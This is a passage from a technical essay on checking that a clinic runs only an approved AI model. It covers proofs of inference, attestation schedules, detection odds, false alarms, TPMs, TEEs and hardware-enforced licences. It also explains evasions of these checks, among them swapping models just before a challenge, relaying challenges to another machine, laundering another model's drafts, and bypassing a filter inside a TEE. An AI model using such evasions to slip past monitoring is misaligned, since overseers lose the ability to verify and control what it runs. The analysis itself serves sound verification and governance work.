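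Other schemes check only a sample of a single run. The machine commits to all its intermediate results, and the verifier asks to see a few of them. Jin and colleagues replay the chosen portion inside an enclave. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* uses no enclave, and its verifier checks the opened values in about 12 milliseconds. With either method, a cheater who falsifies only a small part of the calculation may go undetected, so both give up some certainty for speed.

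Both of IMMACULATE's main assumptions fail at the clinic. It assumes that test requests cannot be distinguished from ordinary ones, but the workstation can distinguish the supplier's requests from the doctors'. Its threat model also excludes anyone willing to use extra computing power to run a different model, but a clinic might do this to get answers that the approved model does not give.

### The runs that nobody submits

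Even if proofs were free, instant and impossible to forge, they could not show that a clinic used only the approved model. Suppose two clinics each draft 80 notes with that model and send the supplier 80 valid proofs, but a doctor at the second clinic also uses another model on a laptop for 20 difficult cases. The two sets of proofs could be identical, so no check of the proofs alone could distinguish the clinics.

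The proofs establish that every run a clinic submits used the approved model. Exclusivity requires that every run at the clinic use that model, so the supplier also has to know that the clinic submitted all of its runs. Even with better cryptography, a proof about a calculation would contain no information about whether runs were left out, because that is a fact about the clinic's computers and staff.

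Zhou and colleagues define service integrity for hosted services as the promised model answering every request in the customer's workload. The customer sent those requests, so they can tell when a reply arrives without a proof. The clinic's supplier is in a weaker position because it sends none of the doctors' requests and has no list of them to compare with the proofs.

Permitted use stays unproved for the same kind of reason, because what a doctor does with a proved paragraph happens outside the calculation.

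### How to make hidden runs useless or visible

One way around the problem is to make outputs worthless without a proof. For example, an insurer might pay for a visit only if the note came with a valid proof, so the clinic would earn nothing from a note written by an unapproved model. This works when an output has value only if someone else accepts it, as with contributions to *INTELLECT-2*, which count only if the project takes them. It does not work for advice, because a doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis on a laptop has already benefited from it, with or without a proof.

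A clinic could also launder text by pasting another model's draft into the prompt and telling the approved model to repeat it word for word. The resulting proof would be valid. The insurer could forbid this by fixing the wording of the instructions, but the clinic might hide the draft in the patient's record, the part of the prompt it most wants to keep secret. Hiding the prompt to protect patients therefore makes laundering harder to detect.

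A stricter rule would require every output to carry a proof and give someone a way to notice when one is missing. If an outside company ran the clinic's records system, the system could refuse to file any note without a proof. But notes that doctors type by hand have no proof. If the system accepts them, a doctor can copy in a draft from another model and claim to have typed it, and if it rejects them, doctors can no longer write their own notes. The rule suits outputs that no person could have written, such as an AI agent's commands to a payment system that ignores commands without a proof. All of the agent's payments then have to come from the approved model, even if its owner also runs other models.

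The remaining option is to account for all the computing capacity. Constantin reports that Anthropic thinks regulators could use this approach to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. This is at least conceivable in a data centre, because an inspector can count the chips and compare the proved work with their total capacity. Any hidden work would have to fit within the capacity left unaccounted for, but that may still be a lot. If proofs accounted for 95 percent of the capacity of 10,000 chips, the equivalent of 500 chips would remain unaccounted for.

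At the clinic, the proofs would leave nearly all of the card's time unaccounted for. Proving all 80 notes would occupy a suitable card for about two hours a day. If a draft takes ten seconds, the card could produce nearly 8,000 more in the other 22 hours. To prevent this, the supplier could try to keep the card busy or fill its memory with random data, but it would also have to do this on the doctors' laptops and every other computer they could reach, because a 4-gigabyte model runs on most of them.

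## How often must proofs be issued?

Each proof covers one moment or one run of the model, so a series of proofs leaves gaps. The clinic's supplier can shorten the gaps by asking for proofs more often, but this deters cheating only if the clinic can't predict when a check will come or hide violations once it begins.

### Measurement and collection

When the supplier sends a nonce, the workstation measures its files and reports the result at once. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, separated these two steps for small devices that run unattended. Their device measures its own memory on a schedule and stores the results, and the verifier collects them later. The record for time t is

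(t, H(memory), MAC(K, t, H(memory))).

The last item is a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the secret key K can compute.

The design has two intervals. T_M is the time between measurements, and a deviation that starts and ends within it leaves no record. T_C is the time between collections, and it determines how long the verifier may wait to learn about a recorded deviation. Suppose the workstation measures itself every hour and the supplier collects the records once a day. A 20-minute deviation can fall between two measurements and go unrecorded. A two-hour deviation will appear in at least one record, but the supplier may not see that record until 25 hours after the deviation began. Measuring every 10 minutes would catch the 20-minute deviation without extra messages, and collecting twice a day would shorten the supplier's wait without extra hashing.

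Collection takes very little time. On a test board with 10 megabytes of memory to check, a fresh measurement took about 286 milliseconds, while handing over stored records took 0.015 milliseconds. If the device can hold n records, the time between collections (T_C) can be at most n times the time between measurements (T_M), because after that new records overwrite ones the verifier has not collected.

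*ESAU* (2026), a protocol for checking groups of connected devices, recommends choosing the interval based on the threat, the security required and the device's computing power. For an honest but careless clinic, the choice depends mainly on how much damage a mistake could do before someone notices it. If an automatic update replaces the approved weights, the wrong model could draft up to 80 notes before a daily check detects the change, or about 10 before an hourly check, assuming an eight-hour working day.

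Separating measurement from collection depends on hardware to work against a dishonest owner. Malware on Carpent and colleagues' device can delete or alter the stored records, but it cannot read the key K to forge new ones, so missing or damaged records reveal it. It also cannot change the clock. If it could, it might delete a bad record, set the clock back, and have the device make a clean record for the same hour after the malware had left.

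The clinic's administrator can read any key on the disk and set the clock to any time, so they could write all 24 hourly records in the last few minutes before the supplier collects them. In a software-only scheme, the supplier therefore can't learn from stored records what a dishonest clinic did that day. Only answers to fresh nonces count as evidence, so T_M and T_C become the same interval.

### The chance of catching a six-hour deviation

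Suppose the supplier sends one challenge a day on average, and the clinic uses an unapproved model for six hours. Assume for the moment that any challenge arriving during those six hours reveals the unapproved model.

If the clinic knows that the challenge always comes at 9 a.m., it can start at 10 and never be caught. If the time is fixed but the clinic doesn't know it, the six hours cover a quarter of the day, so the chance of detection is 25 percent. But the clinic will know the time after the first challenge. Choosing a new random time each day is better, but once the day's challenge has come, the clinic knows there won't be another before midnight.

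A schedule can avoid this if the time already spent waiting gives no information about the time left. The exponential distribution has this property, which mathematicians call memorylessness. If checks come at an average rate of λ per day, the chance that none comes during a deviation of d days is e^(−λd), so the chance of detection is

1 − e^(−λd).

With λ = 1 and d = 0.25, this is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 percent. The result is slightly below 25 percent because random checks sometimes bunch together, and two checks in the same six hours are no better than one.

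| Daily check | One six-hour deviation | Ten six-hour deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, known to the clinic | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed time, unknown to the clinic | 25% | 25% if always at the same hours, 94% if at random hours |
| Exponential intervals | 22% | 92% |

Random checks work well against repeated cheating, as the last column shows. Ten six-hour deviations add up to 2.5 days, so an average of one random check a day has a 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92 percent, chance of catching at least one, whichever hours the clinic chooses. To reach 95 percent for a single six-hour deviation, the supplier would need about 12 random checks a day. With one check a day on average, about one in 20 of the exponential intervals between checks would exceed three days. That is a long time for a careless clinic's mistake to go unnoticed, so the supplier might add a fixed daily check.

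Das, Wedaj and colleagues (2020), in *AIRMED*, used exponential intervals for networks of cheap devices that check themselves for malware. Because these intervals are memoryless, an attacker cannot predict the next check and restore the original program just before it. After each clean check, a device lengthens its average wait by one unit of time, up to a limit. When a neighbouring device reports that it is corrupt, the device doubles its rate of checking. The supplier could similarly check all its clinics more often after one of them failed. Checking less often after clean results is riskier when the suspect is the owner, because a clinic could behave well for some months and start cheating once checks had become rare.

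### What happens when the challenge arrives

These percentages assume that the clinic can't restore the approved model between receiving a challenge and answering it, but on an ordinary workstation it can. Reading the 4-gigabyte model from a disk that delivers 3 gigabytes a second takes 1.3 seconds. Hashing it can take 12 seconds, so any deadline that an honest machine could meet would probably leave time for the swap. A script could watch for challenges, load the approved model, answer, and switch back. The chance of detection would then fall from 22 percent to zero, and it would stay at zero even if the supplier sent a hundred challenges a day.

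Often the clinic would not have to reload anything. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold both models at once, and if the proof is just a file hash, an idle copy on the disk is enough because of the honest-copy problem.

De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020) examined this gap between time of check and time of use (TOCTOU) in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*. They point out that malware can erase itself when it notices an incoming request, even if it does not know the schedule. Self-started checks like those in *ERASMUS* avoid giving this warning but still leave gaps between measurements.

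Checking often enough to catch all malware would take up too much of a device's time. Suppose the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to enter a device, do its work and erase itself. To be sure of catching it, the device must never go a million cycles without a check. On the small chip that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used, checking 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second, so the device would spend almost 80 percent of its time on checks. Random intervals have the same problem, because even the longest interval must be shorter than a million cycles to guarantee detection.

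At the clinic, loading an unapproved model, drafting one note in ten seconds and restoring the approved model takes about 13 seconds. If each check took 12 seconds and had to start within 13 seconds of the last one ending, the workstation would spend nearly half its time on checks.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose RATA, which adds a small circuit to the chip. The circuit detects any write to program memory and records the time of the latest change where no software can alter it. The next attestation covers this record as well as the program. If the recorded time is later than the last authorised update, somebody has changed the program since then, even if they have already changed it back. For devices without a secure clock, another version records the first challenge received after a change, so the verifier can work out which two checks the change happened between.

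Both versions added less than 5 percent to the chip's logic and storage registers. They can also make checks faster, because if the record shows no change since the last full check, the device only has to attest the 32-byte record. This took about a tenth of the time needed to attest 4 kilobytes of program memory.

RATA works because these chips can run programs only from program memory, so a record of changes to that memory covers every program that could have run. A workstation, however, can load a model from any folder or plugged-in drive, so even a perfectly reliable record that the approved file has not changed since March would not solve the honest-copy problem. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) make the same point about measurements of AI models on small devices in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*.

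Without protected hardware, both places the supplier could keep the timer have a drawback. If the supplier draws the random times in its own office, the clinic can't predict them, but it knows a check has begun when a challenge arrives. If the timer is on the workstation, no message has to arrive, but the administrator can read the timer. Carpent and colleagues also suggest irregular intervals, which they generate from the secret key, and they require hardware that stops other software from reading the timer.

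### How much detection is enough to deter?

A supplier doesn't need to catch every deviation if the clinic is a covert adversary, willing to cheat only when it is unlikely to be caught. Aumann and Lindell introduced this type of adversary in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010), for cryptographic protocols in which several parties jointly compute a result from their private data. They thought it described many businesses and governments, which might cheat but could not tolerate the embarrassment of exposure. Their protocols detect an attempt to cheat with at least a chosen probability ε, called the "deterrence factor".

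A lower ε makes the protocol cheaper. In one of their designs, one party prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation, and the other party opens all but one to inspect them. Three copies are enough for an ε of one half, and about nine tenths takes ten. Aumann and Lindell leave the choice of ε to the circumstances, because a party may weigh the risk of being caught against the benefit of cheating. For a party that cares only about money, cheating doesn't pay if

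ε × penalty > gain.

The clinic's threshold is the 2.5 percent a month calculated earlier. Suppose it uses an unapproved model for six hours on each of 20 working days a month, which adds up to five full days. Setting 1 − e^(−5λ) equal to 0.025 gives λ ≈ 0.005 checks a day, or one random check every 200 days on average. If every check exposed any deviation under way at the time, about two surprise checks a year would be enough to deter the clinic.

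If a check exposes only a fraction q of the deviations it coincides with, the supplier must check 1/q times as often as it would if checks exposed all of them. At q = 1 percent, it would need a check every two days, which is still easy. If a script can restore the approved model in time for each check, q is 0 and no frequency deters anyone. Money is therefore better spent on a check that the clinic can't evade than on more frequent checks.

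Using several kinds of check doesn't necessarily raise ε either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that a rational cheater will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the weakest check roughly determines the whole system's chance of catching cheating. If the supplier checked the workstation hourly but ignored the doctors' laptops, a clinic that wanted to cheat would use the laptops.

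Deterrence also weakens when a failed check could have an innocent explanation. In one version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, an imaginary trusted party announces which participant cheated. A mismatched hash doesn't show whether anyone cheated, so the clinic can blame an update or a failing disk. If the supplier accepts nine explanations out of ten, it penalizes only a tenth of the cheating it detects. The clinic could even cause a few harmless failures early on to make later ones look normal. But if the supplier cancelled the contract after every failure, it would soon lose honest customers.

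A high chance of eventual detection is not enough for some harms, because the time to respond is limited. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause advanced AI development. Monitoring deters one country from secretly breaking the agreement only if the other can find out in time to respond. In Gan's example, a rival that could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. For the clinic, the deadline might be the day a specialist acts on a badly drafted letter. A report a week later may support a penalty, but it would come too late to protect the patient.

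### Fifty false alarms a day

Suppose the supplier checks 10,000 machines, all of them compliant, and each check has a 0.5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, close to the rate Ivanov and colleagues estimated for SAGE's timed checks. Daily checks would then produce 50 false alarms a day, and hourly checks 1,200. Over a year of daily checks, each machine would have an 84 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

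Real deviations are hard to find among so many false alarms. If 10 of the machines deviated for six hours every day, and random daily checks caught each one 22 percent of the time, the supplier would see about two genuine alarms a day and 50 false ones. Any single alarm would have about a 4 percent chance of being genuine.

Repeating a failed check removes most alarms caused by random variation. Two failures in a row would have a probability of 0.005², so 10,000 daily checks would produce a double failure about once every four days. But a retry gives a dishonest clinic time to restore the approved model. The supplier should therefore record the first failure even if the retry succeeds.

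These records become informative as they accumulate. In 90 days, a compliant machine would average 0.45 first failures, and only about 12 of the 10,000 would have four or more. A machine that deviated for six hours every day would average 20, if the first check worked as intended. The supplier could investigate only machines with four or more failures instead of every alarm, which would cut its work from 50 cases a day to about 12 a quarter, plus the noncompliant machines.

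Retries make less sense for file hashes, which have no random variation. If the hash is wrong at noon and right five minutes later, either the machine misread the file or somebody changed it and then restored it, so a successful retry is a reason to investigate.

The calculations also assume that false alarms are independent, and many are not. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues with Keylime, an open-source system that continuously checks servers with the help of a security chip, in which unexpected operating system updates made honest machines fail. Such an update can reach thousands of machines on the same day, and they will fail every retry until the verifier accepts the new files. Ruffin and colleagues reduced the problem by generating the list of accepted files dynamically. The clinic's supplier could add the hashes of its own new version to the list before releasing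 it, but it doesn't control when Microsoft or a driver manufacturer releases an update, which is a good reason to keep the manifest short.

### Missed reports and expiring permission

A report may fail to arrive because the internet connection is down, a technician has switched off the workstation, or the clinic is withholding evidence of a deviation. If missed reports have no consequences, a dishonest clinic can ignore any challenge that would reveal a deviation.

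Carpent and colleagues met the same problem with devices that have urgent work to do. One of their small processors needed 7 seconds to measure 10 kilobytes of memory, which is too long to interrupt a safety-critical task. They considered letting the device abort a measurement, but malware could then abort every measurement and claim urgent work as the reason. The device could instead postpone a measurement to the end of a longer window. The verifier still needs outside information, or a policy, to judge whether each excuse is valid.

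Recording why a machine has no valid report is useful. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied an emergency vehicle that requests a green light from a roadside computer. The computer must show that nobody has tampered with it, but its evidence is renewed only at intervals. A yes-or-no check would report "trusted" even if the evidence was old. Nikou and colleagues instead distinguish refusals due to failed integrity, stale evidence and decisions that come too late for the vehicle to use.

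The same distinction would help the supplier, since a wrong hash requires an investigation but an overdue report may require only a phone call. Nikou and colleagues also separate the normal interval between reports from the longest gap that the verifier tolerates. If the supplier expects a report every day but tolerates three days of silence, it may still list a machine as compliant three days after the machine last sent evidence.

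Each accepted report renews a clinic's permission for a fixed period, and the permission ends if no new report arrives in that time. Suppose 2 percent of honest machines miss any given daily report. If one missed report ended the permission, about 200 of the 10,000 clinics would lose it every day. If it took three misses in a row, and misses were independent, only about one clinic in the whole group would lose its permission every 12 days. In practice, misses cluster, because a clinic that closes for a week's holiday misses every report that week.

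The longer period also means a dishonest clinic could report every third day and use an unapproved model on the other two. The supplier can limit this by also capping the total number of missed reports per month. When a machine comes back online, the supplier can demand an answer to a fresh nonce before renewing the permission, but that answer shows only the machine's state after its return. Hourly records from the offline period would help if hardware protected the key and clock. Without that protection, the administrator could have fabricated them all shortly before reconnecting.

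Expiry has an effect only if something stops when the permission ends. In *AttestLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking language models on users' devices, a protected part of the processor must receive attestation messages within a set time. If they don't arrive, a hypervisor, the software layer beneath the operating system, halts the applications outside the protected part. On the clinic's workstation, ordinary software would have to do the halting, and the administrator could remove it. The supplier could still withhold updates and support, though Oesch and colleagues note that revoking a device's credentials cannot recover weights someone has already extracted.

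Automatic shutdown can also harm honest users. Oesch and colleagues warn that interrupting a heart monitor because of a false alarm can be as harmful as an attack, and they want designers to decide in advance what a disconnected device may keep doing. Shutting down the clinic's model would be less serious because it drafts paperwork, but it could still delay a referral letter. A reasonable agreement might let the workstation draft notes for three days without a connection, then require staff to write them by hand until the workstation answers a new challenge.

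## What does hardware anchoring add, and where does it fail?

Many of the difficulties so far arise because the clinic's administrator can read every key on the workstation and rewrite every program that measures it. Hardware anchoring removes both abilities by basing the report on a key that software cannot read out of a chip and on measurements that software can add to but not erase.

### How a hardware-backed report works

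The usual chip for this purpose is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor separate from the main one. According to Microsoft's *Trusted Platform Module Technology Overview*, it has a unique key burned into it, resists tampering and stores measurements of the start-up process. If the clinic's workstation had a TPM and the supplier had set up the software to use it, a report could work as follows:

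1. When the workstation starts, a fixed piece of firmware hashes the next program in the start-up sequence and passes the hash to the TPM before running that program.
2. Each program does the same for the next one, up to the program that runs the model.
3. That program hashes the weights, instructions and filter as it loads them, and passes these hashes to the TPM too.
4. The supplier sends a nonce.
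5. The TPM signs the nonce and its measurements with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed statement is called a quote.
6. The workstation sends the quote, a log of the individual hashes, and a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine TPM from a known manufacturer.
7. The supplier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the log with the hashes it expects.

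The TPM does not store the hashes as a list. It combines them in a register R, which it updates with each new hash m:

R_new = H(R_old, m).

Software can request this update but cannot write a value of its choice into the register, and only a restart resets R to zero. Suppose the start-up programs have hashes a, b and c, so that R ends as H(H(H(0, a), b), c). If the administrator replaces the second program, the first one passes on the replacement's hash before running it, and R ends with a different value. To restore the expected value, the administrator would have to break the hash function. Forging the log doesn't help, because the supplier recomputes R from the log and compares it with the signed value.

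On this one machine, such a report can solve the honest-copy problem. The same program hashes the weights and runs them, and the report includes that program's own hash, so the administrator cannot make it hash one file and run another without detection. This works only if the approved operating system stops everyone, including the administrator, from running unlisted programs or altering the memory of running programs. The clinic would have to accept not having full control of its own workstation.

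Sokolov tested the exchange with a stand-in for the model's hash in one of the registers. Each quote also covered the hash of a record of the AI system's actions. The verifier accepted the correct state, flagged a changed model hash, and rejected both an old quote sent in reply to a new nonce and a forged record attached to a valid quote. But the TPM was a software emulator, so the test shows that the protocol works but not that it would withstand a dishonest owner.

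### Security chips, protected processors and protected graphics cards

Unlike a TPM, which records what a machine loads, a trusted execution environment (TEE) shields a running program from the rest of the machine. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a TEE as a region that even the operating system and the hypervisor cannot read or modify. The processor hashes the code it loads there and later signs that hash together with data the code supplies, such as a nonce. SAGE's verifier ran in such a TEE.

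Early TEEs typically held one small program. Newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so existing AI software can run in them unchanged. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

A TEE's report covers only what is inside the TEE. The clinic's supplier could learn that the approved model, running in the protected region, had written a note, but nothing about a second model running outside that region on the same processor. A TPM's report covers everything the workstation has measured since it was switched on. That comes closer to showing that no other model ran, but the supplier has to recognise every driver and system update in the log.

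Large models run mostly on graphics cards, which a processor's TEE does not protect by itself. Confidential computing on graphics cards extends the protection to them. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the protected virtual machine uses the card only after getting a signed report from it and checking that its firmware and settings are as expected.

If the card has no such feature, a TEE can give it the heavy calculations and check the results. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a method based on Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the card returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The TEE picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes about 3n² steps, whereas ordinary matrix multiplication takes about n³. For n = 4,096, the multiplication takes about 1,400 times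 as many steps as one check. A wrong C has at most a one-in-two chance of passing one check, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent checks.

### What phones, laptops and consumer graphics cards contain

Most recent office computers have a TPM because Windows 11 requires one (Intel, *What Is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?*), so the clinic's workstation can probably already produce a quote. But without software that measures the model, the quote would cover only how Windows started, not the weights.

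Graphics cards that support confidential computing are much rarer. For running protected AI software in containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and a server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, along with server processors from AMD and Intel. It lists no consumer GeForce cards. Even the DGX Spark, a desktop machine that NVIDIA sells for AI work, lacks confidential computing, according to a reply on the company's developer forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

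Android phones can generate keys that nobody can export or copy from the phone's protected hardware. The phone produces a certificate for such a key, backed by a chain of signatures that leads to Google, as Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* describes. Phones that launched with Android 7.0 or later and passed the tests for Google's apps should support this, according to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*. The certificate also covers the firmware and operating system. The service attestation.app, which checks phones in this way, lists a hash of all the data that the phone verifies at start-up, but that data does not include a model the user downloads later.

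Phones also have TEEs, but these are too small for a language model. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside developers have limited access to them. Android can run separate virtual machines that its main operating system cannot read, but software called a hypervisor enforces that separation, not the hardware. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, has specified a successor to current phone TEEs that can protect whole virtual machines. Abdollahi and colleagues ran AI agents on a prototype with less than 5.15 percent overhead, but they reported in April 2026 that no chip with the feature was on sale.

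### Checking a phone's model a few layers at a time

A standard phone TEE has 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, far less than the 4 gigabytes of a model like the clinic's. *AttestLLM* therefore keeps the model in ordinary memory, and the TEE examines it in pieces.

Before selling the phone, its maker adjusts the model's weights slightly so that each layer carries a watermark, a hidden signature in the numbers the layer produces. After every 100 tokens of output, the phone copies a few randomly chosen layers into the trusted execution environment (TEE), which runs them on stored inputs and checks for the watermark. If any part of the watermark is missing, the phone blocks the model.

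Suppose somebody has altered t of the model's L layers and each check examines k of them. The chance that one check misses every altered layer is

C(L − t, k) / C(L, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a model with 36 layers, 4 of them altered and 4 examined, this is 35,960 / 58,905, or 61 percent. A 1,000-token conversation includes ten checks, and the chance that all ten miss is 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7 percent. When the experimenters retrained an entire model, every layer failed.

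*AttestLLM*'s checks slowed the model by 8 to 9 percent on average. Running the whole model inside the TEE, one segment at a time, slowed it by 473 to 626 percent, so the checks' overhead was about 62 times lower. These tests used a 512-megabyte protected area created by Android's hypervisor, which is much larger than the 10 to 32 megabytes of a standard TEE.

The scheme also addresses the honest-copy problem. The hypervisor watches which memory the running model occupies, so that nobody can show the TEE one model while using another. The scheme relies on the operating system to identify the right memory. This reliance is reasonable for the threat the designers had in mind, a reseller who replaces the maker's model before the phone reaches a customer. It would be reasonable for the clinic only if the administrator could not change the operating system either.

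### Signed test scores and signed answers

Other systems use TEEs to sign statements about a model's test results or about individual answers. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, a model's owner and an auditor can test a model without showing each other the weights or the questions. The procedure has three stages:

1. If the model needs to be smaller, a TEE quantizes it and signs a record linking the hash of the original to the hash of the new file.
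2. The owner and the auditor send the model and the test to a fresh TEE in encrypted form. The TEE runs the test, then publishes a signed record of the score with the hashes of the model and the test.
3. When a customer later sends a prompt, a TEE returns the answer with a signed record showing that the tested model produced it.

The first stage would let the clinic's supplier link its 4-bit file to the original model. The second stage could give a regulator a score the supplier had no chance to edit.

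Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit Llama model with 8 billion weights on rented Amazon servers. It processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a full-precision copy on an ordinary graphics card. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and 12 cents on the graphics card. At the TEE price, the supplier's 200 dose questions would cost about $2.30 if the questions and answers totaled 40,000 tokens. Most of the extra cost came from using a processor instead of a graphics card, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a protected graphics card to reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

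Chantasantitam and colleagues used a protected graphics card, an H100, with an Intel processor. Their system signs records of retraining, quantization, testing and conversations, and adds less than 11 percent to the running time of common operations. It can also record which training data a model used. Training datasets are often too large for protected memory, and training programs read them in random order, which would change an ordinary hash. So the system uses a hash that gives the same result in any order. A simple version hashes each entry separately and adds up the results.

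Hardware signatures take much less computation than cryptographic proofs. A TEE can also keep the prompt secret and sign only its hash. The clinic needs this secrecy, and current proof systems for large models do not offer it. If the clinic bought a server with an H100, its supplier could check that the approved model wrote a particular note without seeing the patient's record. The main obstacle would then be the cost of the server.

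TEEs can also show that a filter was applied. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, run a published filter inside a TEE and route everything an AI agent receives and produces through it. The TEE signs the hash of the filter program together with a hash of the request and the answer, which shows that the filter processed that answer. Responses took 25 to 38 percent longer, and signing took another tenth of a second. Verification caught every attempt to change the filter's code, the signed record or the answer.

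A proof of guardrail does not show how well the filter works. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe messages. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest developer can also test against it until harmful answers get through. The researchers therefore warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

### Signed runs on very small devices

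*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances. Ordinary attestation certifies the installed software but not what the device later computes. A VECODI device instead signs a proof of execution, showing that a particular program ran from start to finish after the nonce arrived and produced a particular result. The verifier doesn't need to see private input such as a camera image. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 percent, to each run.

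The model's supplier can also limit how often the device runs the model, because every run needs a token the supplier has authorised. This would prevent undisclosed runs of that model, since the device's owner never gets a readable copy of the weights, but not runs of other models. If the clinic's model is open-weight, the staff can also download a copy and run it on any machine without a token.

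Kiri and colleagues used devices with only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, running small models such as image classifiers. They showed that the signing itself need not add much overhead. For a language model on a workstation, the harder task is protecting the graphics card and several gigabytes of memory while the model runs.

### Gaps in what the hardware measures

A chip can attest only to what it has been set up to measure, and many systems measure only the software that loads at launch, often before the weights are loaded. On the Amazon servers that Schnabl and colleagues used, the launch measurement covers a base image, and large files such as weights must be copied in afterwards. A report based on that measurement alone would be the same for any model. Schnabl and colleagues' program therefore hashes the weights itself and adds the hash to the signed record, but Sokolov notes that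 not every deployment does this.

Even a complete measurement describes the code as it was when the processor loaded it. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running program, the measurement does not change. Jin and colleagues give the example of an agent that executes its own commands inside the TEE and bypasses the filter. The TEE would keep signing answers with the approved program's hash.

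*The Proxy Knows Too Much* says that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". A familiar hash is reassuring only if somebody has examined the source code and others can rebuild exactly the same program from it. A smaller program is easier to examine. The trusted core of Arm's new design has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor, which no longer has to be trusted. Kiri and colleagues cut the amount of code in the most privileged area by 96 percent by keeping the code that runs the model outside it.

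Formal verification can go further than examination by proving mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of error. It used to be too expensive for most software, but its cost is falling now that AI models can write many of the proofs. Flaws in the measured code are therefore a less serious objection now, at least for small, well-defined programs. However, a proof covers only the properties specified for it. It might show that every answer passes through the clinic's filter without showing that the filter recognises every way of phrasing a drug dose.

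### A genuine chip in the wrong place

The manufacturer's certificate shows that a genuine chip signed the report, but not that the chip is in the machine the doctors use. The clinic could pass the supplier's nonce to a compliant computer elsewhere and return that computer's report. To prevent this, the supplier could record the workstation's TPM key before delivery and accept only reports signed with that key. The supplier would then know which chip had signed the report, but the clinic could leave the workstation running unused while the doctors drafted their notes on laptops.

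IETF's *geoAR* (2026), a draft standard, treats a device's location as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. One method is to time signals between the device and other devices at known locations, as Alpay and Alpay did for graphics cards. Another is to send a trusted person to check, which might be simpler for a clinic. Neither method would show whether the clinic's doctors use other machines.

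### Trust in the manufacturer, and in whoever holds the machine

With hardware anchoring, the supplier no longer has to trust the clinic's software, but it does have to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), this means trusting the manufacturer's signing keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from timing and other side effects. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on the verifier's list of approved software being up to date.

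The clinic and its supplier can probably trust the manufacturer, because a chip company has little reason to take sides between them. If the parties don't trust the same company, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several manufacturers' hardware and letting each party decide which result to believe. But every TEE then holds the secret weights and questions, so a flaw in any TEE could expose both.

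Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reported that physical attacks published in 2025 undermined attestation on current processors, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company treats such attacks as out of scope. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* concludes that a valid attestation report no longer implies intact hardware, and that somebody must separately vouch for who holds the machine and how well they protect it. In a cloud data centre, the operator can do this for its customers, but at the clinic the party holding the machine is the one under suspicion, so it can't vouch for itself.

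Hardware anchoring is therefore most useful against owners who would change software but would not tamper with a chip. This group probably includes most clinics. It probably also includes many covert adversaries, because a failed attempt to tamper could leave physical traces that are harder to explain than a wrong hash.

### Chips that could enforce rules

A report lets the supplier detect a violation but does not prevent it. If the TPM's quote shows an unapproved model, the doctors can keep using it while the supplier decides what to do. To prevent the violation, the hardware would have to control something the owner needs. A TPM can already withhold the key to an encrypted disk when its checks fail, and the supplier could protect a secret model the same way. This would prevent unapproved software from accessing the approved model, but it wouldn't stop the clinic from running a different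 model.

Some researchers want AI chips that enforce rules directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. If the clinic's workstation had such a chip, the chip would stop working when its licence expired, and the administrator could not get around this simply by deleting a program.

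In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a more general system for the chips in AI data centres. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The processor monitors how the chip is used and checks this against a set of rules, which it updates only with the approval of parties named in advance. The enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering.

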